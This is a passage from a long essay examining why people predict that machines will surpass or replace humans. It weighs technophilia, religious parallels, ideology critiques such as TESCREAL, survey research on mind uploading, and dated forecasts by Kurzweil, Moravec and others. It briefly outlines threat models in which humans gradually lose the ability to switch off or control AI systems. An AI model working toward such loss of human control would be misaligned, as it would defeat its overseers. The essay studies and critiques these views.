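Andreessen (2023), a Silicon Valley admirer of Marinetti, paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* without naming it. The source is the seventh point of Marinetti's Futurist manifesto, which declares that beauty exists only in struggle and that poetry should be a violent attack on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen keeps nearly all of this but replaces poetry with technology. He leaves out the Futurist manifesto's praise of war, its scorn for women and its call to flood the museums. He also says he believes in "the eros of the train, the car, the electric light, the skyscraper". He names Marinetti only at the end, in a list of "patron saints" that also includes Nietzsche, Land and Kurzweil.

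The change from poetry to technology is bigger than it looks, because Andreessen wants results. He credits technology with the Green Revolution against hunger, electric light against darkness and vaccines against pandemics. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, a view known as solutionism, and that everything good follows from economic growth. If technology stopped helping people, he would lose most of his case for it. So he is mainly the optimist of his title, though he is also romantic about skyscrapers. His firm makes its money by investing in technology companies, so he also has a financial reason to be enthusiastic about technology, whether or not he loves it.

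Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" but firmly denies that it will make people obsolete, whereas Marinetti wanted his successors to throw him away. "All the machines work for us," Andreessen writes, and he says that people will always be the masters of technology. He thinks comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do, but it did not guarantee the doctor in the clinic a wage she could live on.

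He borrows from Nietzsche more openly. He quotes a long passage about the last man, whom he calls "our enemy", and accuses his opponents of *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of people who turn their own weakness into a morality. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", he recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork, which fit an engineering degree much better than they fit Nietzsche's overhuman.

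Nicholas Low, who has studied Nietzsche at Harvard's centre for world religions, thinks Andreessen has misunderstood the last man. In *Superhuman Fantasies* (The Point, May 2026), Low argues that Nietzsche's superhuman no longer treats suffering as an objection to life, as the laughing shepherd shows. Andreessen hopes technology will end suffering, so Low thinks his supermen would be "the 'last men' par excellence". Low adds that Nietzsche's first book attacks the belief that knowledge can heal every ill. Andreessen also praises markets for diverting people who might otherwise raise armies into "peacefully productive pursuits", which fits poorly with his description of himself as a conqueror. An article in City Journal likewise concludes that Nietzsche would have rejected techno-optimism as another form of Christianity without God.

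Low is right that last men care about safety and comfort. But Zarathustra objects to them mainly because they no longer strive, and people can install air conditioning and still have ambitions. Andreessen wants people to strive all the time, and he opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn them into zoo animals.

A line that Andreessen quotes is better evidence of misuse. In it, the last man is despicable because he "can no longer despise himself". Zarathustra wanted his listeners to despise themselves, but Andreessen directs all his contempt at other people's ideas.

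### Who approves of mind uploading

A love of machines doesn't clearly produce a belief that humans are obsolete in any of these cases. A few famous enthusiasts can't settle the question, but psychologists have studied larger numbers of ordinary people. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) report four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* Everyone read a story about a scientist who undergoes a version of Moravec's operation, then rated how acceptable his actions were.

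In all four studies, people who were more interested in science fiction approved more, but the difference was modest. In the last study, of 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations, each extra point of interest in science fiction went with about a fifth of a point more approval, both on seven-point scales. Interest in science fiction, sexual disgust and concern for moral purity together explained only 9% of the differences in approval.

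Another study by Laakasuo and colleagues comes closer to testing for technophilia. Each of 160 visitors to a Finnish library read that the scientist had moved his mind into either a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. If people approved of uploading because they loved machines, they should have approved less of the move into the chimpanzee. The researchers found no significant difference, although with about forty people in each group they could easily have missed a small one.

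Later work suggests other motives. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues gave a similar story to 1,007 English-speaking adults. Approval of uploading correlated with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas (0.26) and with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for personal gain (0.18). It was lower among people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters (−0.32). The study is weak evidence that uploading appeals mainly to manipulative or callous people, because Machiavellianism accounts for only about 3% of the differences in approval, and the researchers had instead predicted a link with psychopathy, which was not well supported.

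*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) looked at the same 1,007 people's beliefs about death. Approval of uploading averaged 4.58 out of 7 among those who thought death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. This fits the idea that some people want uploading as a substitute for heaven, in which case they want it for what it would do for them.

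These studies measured approval, and a person can approve of something without expecting it to happen. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, asked about approval and expectation separately in a survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support developing the technology for uploading minds, but overall they were not significantly more likely to expect anyone to develop it. Men supported developing it more than women did but were no more likely to expect it. The average respondent leaned slightly against developing the technology but slightly towards expecting it.

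However, people who closely followed science and technology news supported uploading more and thought it more likely. Following technology news may be a better sign of loving technology than watching science fiction, so perhaps loving technology does affect belief. It is just as possible that these people had read more about the subject and that the news made it sound feasible. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first. None of these researchers asked whether machines will make human intelligence obsolete, which someone could expect without believing in uploading.

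### People who expect it and dread it

Many of the people who make the forecast are not looking forward to the result, which counts against the idea that the forecast comes from a love of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traces his unease to meeting Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. He came to accept much of what Kurzweil expected but drew the opposite conclusion, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans "an endangered species". He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

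Vinge, Christiano and Yudkowsky have also feared the machines they expected, but most of these people liked technology long before they feared it. Vinge wrote science fiction, and Yudkowsky set out to build the kind of machine he now wants to stop. Oppenheimer's case shows that a person can both love and dread a technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whom Joy quotes at length, is a better example of someone who feared such machines without being a technophile. He killed three people with home-made bombs because he hated industrial society. Kaczynski argued that if scientists built machines that did everything better than people, people would drift into depending on them until they could no longer switch them off. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument thirty years later.

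Love of technology probably affects who hears the forecast and takes it seriously, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the same gaps whether the reader likes machines or dislikes them.

Love of technology could have more influence on the dates people predict. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, compared her colleagues' predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds with their ages. The predicted dates tended to fall around the colleagues' seventieth birthdays, when they could still expect to be alive. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a larger collection of predictions about human-level AI and did not find it. Maes may still have been right about her colleagues, since someone who hopes to be uploaded has more at stake in the date than someone who only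 expects human-level AI.

Technophilia is most useful for explaining why some people welcome the prospect. Moravec and Yudkowsky both expected machines far more intelligent than humans, so the forecast alone can't explain why Moravec was content for them to take our place. Successionists usually say that they care about minds, not machines. To test whether that is their only reason, suppose that dolphins would evolve in a few million years into beings as wise and happy as any machine could be, if people left them the planet. Someone who thinks that better minds deserve the future should be willing to make way for the dolphins, but no movement advocates this. The comparison is a little unfair, because machines could arrive much sooner. But Sutton also wants people to take pride in the beings they design, and nobody could take that sort of pride in a dolphin.

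## The claim read as religion and as ideology

Critics suspect other motives behind the prophecy besides love of machines. Some think people believe it because it offers what Christianity used to offer them, an escape from a bad world into endless life. Others call it an ideology, a set of beliefs that serves somebody's interest and hides real social conditions from those who hold it. Bendle makes both charges in one paper, but they need different evidence. Comparing transhumanists with religious believers may support the first charge, but the second requires showing whose interest the belief serves.

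### Monks, Columbus and the extropians

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Christian thinkers in the early Middle Ages began to see the useful arts, such as building and metalwork, as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost at the Fall. In the twelfth century, the Italian abbot Joachim of Fiore prophesied a new age on earth. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, cites Noble's evidence that Columbus shared Joachim's views and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help to free Jerusalem. Noble extended this history to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. He wrote that engineers in these fields may prize rationality, but "their true inspiration lies elsewhere", in a quest for salvation.

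Noble showed that many inventors had religious hopes. But almost everybody in medieval Europe had them, including people who invented nothing, so it is hard to know how much these hopes explain invention. Monks also built watermills, presumably for the practical purpose of grinding grain.

In the same year, John Bozeman studied technological millenarianism, the expectation that science will soon bring a perfect age. He compared Christian Scientists, cryonicists and extropians in modern America. According to Bendle, Bozeman found that the extropians had their own account of the last days, in which the growth of information becomes almost vertical and transforms society and people's minds. Bozeman also noticed that the perfect age resembled the present, "only better—with greater personal wealth, longer lives, and better sex". This differs from Christianity, since Jesus taught that people would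 not marry after the resurrection.

Torres's reference entry *TESCREAL* traces the modern movements partly to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose link with religion is plain. Its founder, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, was a devout Orthodox Christian who thought people had a duty to bring their dead ancestors back to life through science, and to settle other planets so that everyone would have room. Writers such as Moravec, however, make no appeal to God, so the argument that their ideas are religious depends on how good the parallels are.

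### How close the parallels are

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, drew the parallels most carefully in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). An apocalypse, strictly speaking, is a text in which God reveals hidden things, often including how the world will end. The Book of Revelation is the best known, and 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch are Jewish examples. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise four beliefs that Geraci found in Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books as well as in the ancient texts:

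1. The world divides into two, with mind and software on one side and body and hardware on the other.
2. People are unhappy in the present world because biological minds learn slowly and then die.
3. A glorious new world will replace it, as machine intelligence spreads through the universe. Moravec calls this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil describes the universe as "waking up".
4. People can enter the new world by moving their minds into machines.

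Geraci also finds a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's version, technology first creates a paradise on earth and then eliminates biological life.

Some of these parallels are much closer than others.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Likeness |
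|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | The wicked rule | Bodies are slow and die | Weak |
| Coming rupture | God ends the age at a time he has chosen | People build machines that improve themselves | Close in speed, not in cause |
| New bodies | God raises the dead and transforms the living | Engineers move minds into machines | Close |
| Eternal life | Without end, after a judgement | As long as the hardware and energy last, with no judgement | Partial |

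The promise of new bodies is the closest parallel. In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul says that the dead will rise with bodies that cannot decay and that the living will change "in the twinkling of an eye". Moravec's patient also wakes up in a better body, and Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that an AI can one day recreate him. But this parallel weakens Geraci's first one, because Paul wanted a new body, not a mind without one. The idea that the mind is better off without a body owes more to Plato.

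The apocalyptic belief that the present is corrupt has the weakest match in Moravec and Kurzweil. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch mourn Jerusalem, which the Romans destroyed in the year 70, and ask why God let the wicked win. Moravec complains that neurons are slow. Kurzweil doesn't think the present is bad, because he argues that progress has been speeding up for billions of years.

The ancient apocalypses also comforted people with the promise that God would win. Kurzweil offers much the same comfort, but Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill believers and unbelievers alike, with nothing afterwards. Geraci's account therefore fits the optimists much better than the people who are most afraid.

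Even a close match doesn't show that Moravec borrowed from the Bible. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, begins his history of the movement with Gilgamesh's search for immortality, a story older than any book of the Bible. Some Chinese emperors poisoned themselves with elixirs meant to make them immortal. People who dread death may keep coming up with the same idea without borrowing it.

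### Prophets and salesmen

Even if Geraci is right about every parallel with religion, the parallels don't show whether the predicted machines will arrive. Columbus thought his voyages fulfilled a prophecy, and he did find land in the west, though not the land he was looking for.

The claim's resemblance to religion gives people a reason to check it carefully, especially when the person making it has something to sell. In the November 2026 essay *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn compares Elon Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036" to a preacher saying the millennium is coming and asking the congregation to hand over its money now. The suspicion is reasonable, since Musk sells cars, rockets and AI, and customers who expect money to become worthless may spend it more freely.

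Kahn is less fair to Nick Bostrom, whom he accuses of launching a religion with a 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation. Kahn says Bostrom thinks we probably do. Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost all that could run them choose not to, or we are almost certainly in one. He did not claim that the third was more likely than the other two together, so his conclusion offers little basis for a creed.

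Supporters of AI sometimes use religious language themselves. Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur and a Christian, told *Mother Jones* that the technology industry has failed to offer "a coherent apologetic", meaning a reasoned defence of a faith (Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026)). Max More, who dislikes Christianity, has proposed replacing the Christian calendar with one that begins in 1620, when Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*, a book on scientific method. A new religion might want its own calendar, but such a proposal need not be religious, since the French revolutionaries introduced a new calendar to weaken the Church.

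Whether any of this amounts to a religion depends largely on how religion is defined. Geraci and Robinson think that anyone who promises a transcendent future of immortal minds in machines has "engaged in religious work". Émile Torres calls the same hopes a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the purpose religion once gave people. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. If working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, Brennan adds, "I'm all for religion". In Torres's broad sense of the word, the charge is probably true of many transhumanists, but it would be just as true of many socialists and environmentalists.

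### Answering a call

Bendle, who taught at James Cook University in Australia, uses religion mainly to explain how an ideology works. He relies on the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who asked why people accept their place in society when nobody forces them to. Althusser called his answer interpellation, or hailing. In his example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" and a man in the street turns round. By turning, the man accepts that he is the person the policeman meant and that the police are entitled to call him.

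Althusser thought people become subjects, with a settled idea of who they are, by answering such calls from parents, teachers and priests all their lives. His model was the believer whom God calls by name. Bendle argues that in a mostly secular society, another supreme power can take God's place. He thinks this power is now a single global information system, which people describe as present everywhere and all-knowing, and which they expect to give them eternal life.

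According to Bendle, people who answer this call learn to think of themselves as information. He starts from Hayles's history of how scientists came to separate information from bodies, then looks at how popular culture spread the idea. In 2000, for example, *Scientific American* put quantum teleportation on its cover and *New Scientist* ran a similar story. Both magazines admitted that physicists could teleport only the quantum state of a photon, but their pictures showed people being teleported as in *Star Trek*. The programme's makers had introduced teleportation only because landing a spaceship on a new planet every week cost too much to film.

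Bendle thinks the idea caught on because it satisfied an old wish. Medieval Christians believed the universe had a place for the soul as well as for physical things. The science writer Margaret Wertheim argued that modern physics left only physical space, and that cyberspace has taken over the role of heaven. Bendle's grimmest example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members were *Star Trek* fans and killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to leave their bodies for a spaceship behind a comet.

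As a result, he says, people misrecognise themselves as technologically enhanced beings who may one day live as data, when they are really creatures with bodies, living at a particular time and working in an economy that exploits them. A warehouse worker who dreams of uploading her mind may think less about her wages.

That is possible, but Bendle has no evidence from warehouse workers or anyone else exposed to the ideology. He infers its effect from magazines and manifestos. Brewer and Cuddy's survey, in which average opinion was slightly against developing mind uploading, suggests that most people do not identify with it. Interpellation may describe Max More's readers quite well, but they are a small group who sought out his work.

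### Who is in charge, and who "we" are

Bendle also charges that posthumanists credit machines with a power over people that lies elsewhere. He quotes Kurzweil's 1999 claim that practical and ethical issues may delay the merger of people with their technology "but they cannot stop it". Kurzweil also predicted that by 2099 people without implants could not take any meaningful part in conversations with people who had them. Bendle asks who would count as a citizen in such a world, and who would decide. In the nineteenth century, Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte wanted experts to rule because industrial society had become too complicated for democracy. Bendle sees Kurzweil's future as the same idea with computers in place of the experts.

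Bendle thinks people have already given up control of important parts of life to the global market rather than to thinking machines. He points out that Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, wrote approvingly that his favourite kind of distributed computer system was "an exact description of a market economy". Bendle suspects that when Kelly and others describe an all-powerful intelligence, they are really describing capitalism.

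If a publisher dismisses its translators and buys a program, that is the publisher's choice. It could have kept the translators on or shared the savings with them. Translators who say that AI took their jobs are less likely to ask for either.

The publisher may answer that its competitors were already using the program. Bendle would take this as proof that the market, which he calls "the supreme super-intelligence", is in charge. But he would then be making the mistake he accuses Kurzweil of, since a market has no more intentions than a loom, and parliaments change its rules every year. The fact that machines held no power in 2002 also doesn't show that they never could.

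Bendle's last charge is that Max More speaks for a few rich people in rich countries, though he writes that "we" will overcome death and upload "ourselves" as if he were speaking for humanity. Millions of people in Africa and elsewhere were dying of AIDS for lack of a cure, or even a treatment they could afford, and others had lost their legs to landmines. They might have had a different view of what technology does for "us".

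Later events support both sides. Drugs that kept people with HIV alive already existed when Bendle was writing, but a year's treatment had cost about $10,000 in 2000. Indian manufacturers then made copies for a few hundred dollars, campaigners and governments raised the money, and by 2023 more than twenty million Africans were receiving treatment. So the technology did work for the people Bendle had in mind, which he had not expected, but only after a long political fight over who counted as "we".

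Ali makes the same complaint about Geraci, who writes that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali asks whose concerns these are, and argues that predictions of an AI catastrophe are a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people in charge as others challenge them. Geraci and Robinson printed this in their own symposium and praised it. Ali's main evidence is that the people involved are mostly white, male and Western. This shows whose worries get attention, but it isn't enough to show that the group has a strategy.

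### The TESCREAL bundle

The most influential recent version of the charge comes from Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Rationalists here are the community around Yudkowsky, who try to improve how people reason. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important things in ethics.

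Gebru and Torres asked why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they write that the values behind the race are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials had judged them unintelligent.

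Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first worked through breeding. In the second, people would use genetic engineering and other new technologies to improve themselves or their children. Julian Huxley connects the two, since he named transhumanism and also became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959.

Huxley did play a double role, but an idea's ancestry alone doesn't condemn it. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statisticians the concept of correlation, which they still use. The question is whether transhumanism kept the bad parts of eugenics. The worst was force, which nearly all modern transhumanists reject. Another was the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and here Gebru and Torres have a better case. *Disabling Intelligences*, a book Quinn (2026) reviews for the Social Science Research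 Council, connects that habit with the claim that machines will make humans inferior. If a cleverer machine would deserve the world more than we do, it is hard to see why a clever person wouldn't deserve it more than someone with a learning disability. That is a serious objection to successionists, though it doesn't affect someone who predicts that machines will win but hopes they won't.

In a 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people's bodies and make them immortal. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) argues that Thiel goes further than the old eugenicists, who wanted one group of humans to dominate the others, because he wants a new species to take over. Torres uses "digital eugenics"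 to mean the plan to do without biology altogether, by uploading people or building AIs to replace them.

The word "eugenics" becomes less informative as Torres applies it more broadly. Thiel was describing changes he would like for himself, and replacing one's own heart doesn't stop anyone else from having children. The comparison with eugenics is stronger for people who would let machines replace everyone else without asking them.

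*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the argument to the people who work on AI safety. The Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter holds that the "Man" of Western thought never included Black people, and the paper concludes from this that a utopia for all humanity may leave them out again. Bendle's example of AIDS treatment suggests this fear is reasonable, at least for the first few years of any expensive technology.

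One of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can list what to test. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should instead build systems with well-defined purposes. Developers might reply that they can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons. But a system that passes those tests may still fail in a way nobody thought of, and Yudkowsky would readily agree.

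### Members who disagree

Yudkowsky's agreement is awkward for Torres and Gebru, because they count him among the TESCREALists. They also count Marc Andreessen, whose Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023). Brennan points out that the two men want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Torres also supports a moratorium, and so agrees with Yudkowsky, one of the bundle's founders, over Andreessen on the most urgent practical question.

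DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* repeats Torres's answer that accelerationists and effective altruists have nearly identical visions of the future and differ mostly over how to get there. Brennan accepts part of this, and compares the two groups to a Republican and a Democrat, whose agreement on things like elections and free speech would strike a medieval peasant. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that our descendants can and should spread to the stars. Outsiders who come across their quarrel need to know that they share these assumptions, and the acronym helps with that.

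But the acronym is a poor guide to what any one person believes. If 70% of the people in this world accepted each of the seven views, independently of the others, only about 8% would accept all seven. The true figure would be higher because the views tend to go together, but plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Even Globaia, in a sympathetic guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, notes that not everyone grouped under the acronym holds all seven views. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

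Critics have a good answer to the point about restraint. According to *Whose Safety?*, fear of an apocalypse has made members of the bundle want to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. OpenAI, which Musk says he started out of fear of Google, is an example. But people can have this fear without wanting to build AGI first, as Yudkowsky's case shows.

Another explanation is that rich people worry about extinction because no other harm from AI is likely to reach them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports this as a common complaint among researchers who study the harm that algorithms already do to minorities. It may explain where some of the money goes. But nobody needs to be rich, or to care about the distant future, to be alarmed by a one-in-ten chance that AI kills the eight billion people alive now, which amounts to 800 million deaths on average.

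Longtermism matters more when the chances are tiny. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves, on average,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. Torres is afraid that people who reason this way will sacrifice the living to the unborn. Brennan replies that philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions, and that the big funders in effective altruism divide their money between present and future people. Brennan also admits that members of the movement find it hard to say on what principle they stop following an argument once it becomes monstrous. So Torres is right that the reasoning is dangerous, but has found little evidence that people act on it.

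### Salvation at a profit

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises most of the same movements in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls what they share "the ideology of technological salvation". Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* sets out the ideology's three principles: every human problem is really a problem of technology, solving these problems will be very profitable, and technology will let people escape human limits.

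This is more precise than TESCREAL because a reader can check people against each principle separately. Andreessen fits the first two very well. Yudkowsky once fitted the third, but he now campaigns against the most profitable products in the world. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, handles such cases better. It describes a belief that technology drives history and is the best way to solve any problem, and finds that longtermism can either support this belief or give people reasons to attack it.

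In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell praises Becker for explaining how AI functions as a myth. Farrell compares AI's prophets to the alchemists in Prague who took the Emperor Rudolf II's money by promising him gold and eternal youth. The comparison is funny and partly fair, since governments have staked a great deal on AGI. But AI companies, unlike Rudolf's alchemists, have working products, and Farrell says that Becker has little to tell us about these products.

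Becker does make technical arguments. He says that Mars is too poisonous for people to settle soon. According to Grossman (2025), he also says in *More Everything Forever* that AGI is "at best a long, long way off". His claim about AGI is itself a forecast, and whether it is right depends on what machines can do, not on what their makers hope for. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *More Everything Forever* thinks most technologists are less blinkered than Becker suggests.

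### Government by machine

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore (2026) focuses less on whether machines will become clever than on who already uses them to govern. She defines the Artificial State as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". Lepore was inspired by Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. Arendt warned in 1951 that people could become superfluous, politically under totalitarian rule and economically under automation.

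Jill Lepore thinks it was mostly by accident that public debate moved onto platforms owned by a few companies. In a Texas Public Radio interview, *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), her example is opinion polling. George Gallup sent people to knock on doors, and once enough Americans had telephones, pollsters called them instead. Nobody meant any harm. Many such steps, each sensible, led to the present situation. Her account is more believable than a conspiracy, and it resembles the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

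Lepore also compares rule by machine to rule by divine right. According to *Rule by automation*, Szalai's review of the book, kings claimed authority from God, whom nobody could question, and republics replaced that mystery with facts citizens could argue about. Now machines are supposed to know what humans cannot, so their owners can again rule by "mystification". The parallel is limited, because a court can order a company to explain how its program decides but could not demand an explanation from God. It does hold for systems whose decisions even their makers can't explain.

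Lepore tells Hedges that a few of the men who run these companies now want to replace democratic states with their own rule. She traces their ideas to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to govern and people to have numbers instead of names. Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather, was one of its leaders in Canada, but this is weak evidence of influence, since Haldeman died when Musk was two. Lepore also suggests that these men read science fiction as boys and mistook its warnings for instructions. Szalai wonders whether better reading skills would really save us.

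According to Szalai, Lepore considers the Artificial State's fall inevitable because its builders understand only half of what they are doing. *The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State*, in The Indian Express, describes a milder conclusion, that people built it and can still take it apart. The milder conclusion is more useful, because if the fall were inevitable, nobody would need to do anything about it.

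Conservatives make similar charges but object to different politics. Mother Jones reports that at a conference in 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told an executive of the software company Palantir that the AI industry consisted of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who see humanity as a bootloader, a program that starts up a larger system. He also accused them of planning communism, whereas Lepore says they turned libertarian. Miller and Lepore agree that these people hold ordinary humans in contempt, but they can't both be right about the politics, and each attributes to the industry views they already disliked.

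### Transhumanists on the left

Thomas describes two wings of transhumanism, a libertarian one associated with Silicon Valley and a "techno-progressive" one whose best-known member is the American sociologist James Hughes, who calls transhumanism "the Enlightenment on steroids". The libertarians stress each person's right to upgrade, while Hughes wants governments to make sure that everyone can. He could answer Bendle's question about who "we" are by saying that he means everybody and is willing to raise taxes to fund upgrades for all.

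Thomas, whose book is published by Bristol University Press, knows all this and still thinks the project will fail on its own terms. He argues that advanced capitalism works against three values that Max More and Natasha Vita-More claim for transhumanism: inclusivity, plurality and the continual questioning of what we know. Companies that collect data on everyone threaten this questioning. Competition threatens plurality by pushing people to enhance themselves in the same ways, which he calls "transcendent conformity". Inclusivity is threatened because both capitalism and transhumanism tend to treat people as instruments, so some will be left out.

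He also thinks transhumanists have an engineer's habit of treating life as a problem to solve, and prefer what they can measure. They write far more about longer lives and higher intelligence than about well-being, which is harder to measure. David Pearce is an exception, but he too has said that "only hi-tech solutions can ever eradicate suffering from the world".

Thomas is too quick to say that anyone who found the dangers greater than the benefits would contradict transhumanism. Bostrom has spent much of his career on the dangers, and could oppose a particular technology without giving up hope of a better one. But the point about conformity is strong, and Hughes's taxes would not resolve it. Suppose a safe pill lets people manage on four hours' sleep, and the government gives it to everyone for free. Transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", the right to change one's body or leave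 it alone, so nobody has to take the pill. But once most lawyers take it and work sixteen hours a day, a lawyer who wants to sleep for eight will find it hard to keep her job. If they all take it, none of them gains an advantage over the others, but anyone who stops puts their job at risk.

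## How the forecasts and the dismissals have fared

A belief may be true even if the critics are right about whose interest it serves. Philosophers call rejecting a belief just because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. An umbrella seller has a motive for forecasting rain, but the forecast may still be right. The motive matters to people who have only the seller's word to go on, because it gives them less reason to trust it.

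Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much it takes away. The rule multiplies the initial odds of an event by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the forecaster would predict the event if it were coming, divided by how often he would predict it if it weren't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that machines will outdo the best human experts in every field by 2035, and then asks one of three people.

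| Forecaster | Says yes if it is coming | Says yes if it isn't | Reader's estimate after a yes | Reader's estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analyst | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Founder raising money | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
| Lifelong believer | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never says no |

The analyst's yes multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, while the founder's multiplies them by only 1.1. The believer would have said yes whatever the evidence, so that yes leaves the odds unchanged. A critic who treats the believer's enthusiasm as evidence against the prediction is therefore mistaken. The same rule applies to sceptics. A columnist who has called every advance in AI hype for twenty years tells readers very little by doing it again.

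A founder's awkward admission is much more informative than his other claims, and should change a reader's view almost as much as the same statement from an analyst. That is one reason to give weight to Google DeepMind's October report that AI had not measurably sped up its research.

Another company's evidence is harder to weigh. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from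 competitors. Anthropic would have had that motive whether the evidence was strong or weak, so readers can infer little about its strength from the redactions. But outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusion, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

### Predictions with dates

A forecaster's record is usually a better guide than their motives, provided they gave dates. Vinge gave a range in his 1993 essay because he was aware of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

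| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Someone will probably have built an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers match the brain's power | 2020s | Right, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish | 2010 | Wrong |
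| Moravec, 1999 | Robots match human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | People dictate most of the text they write | 2009 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's power | 2019 | Wrong, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

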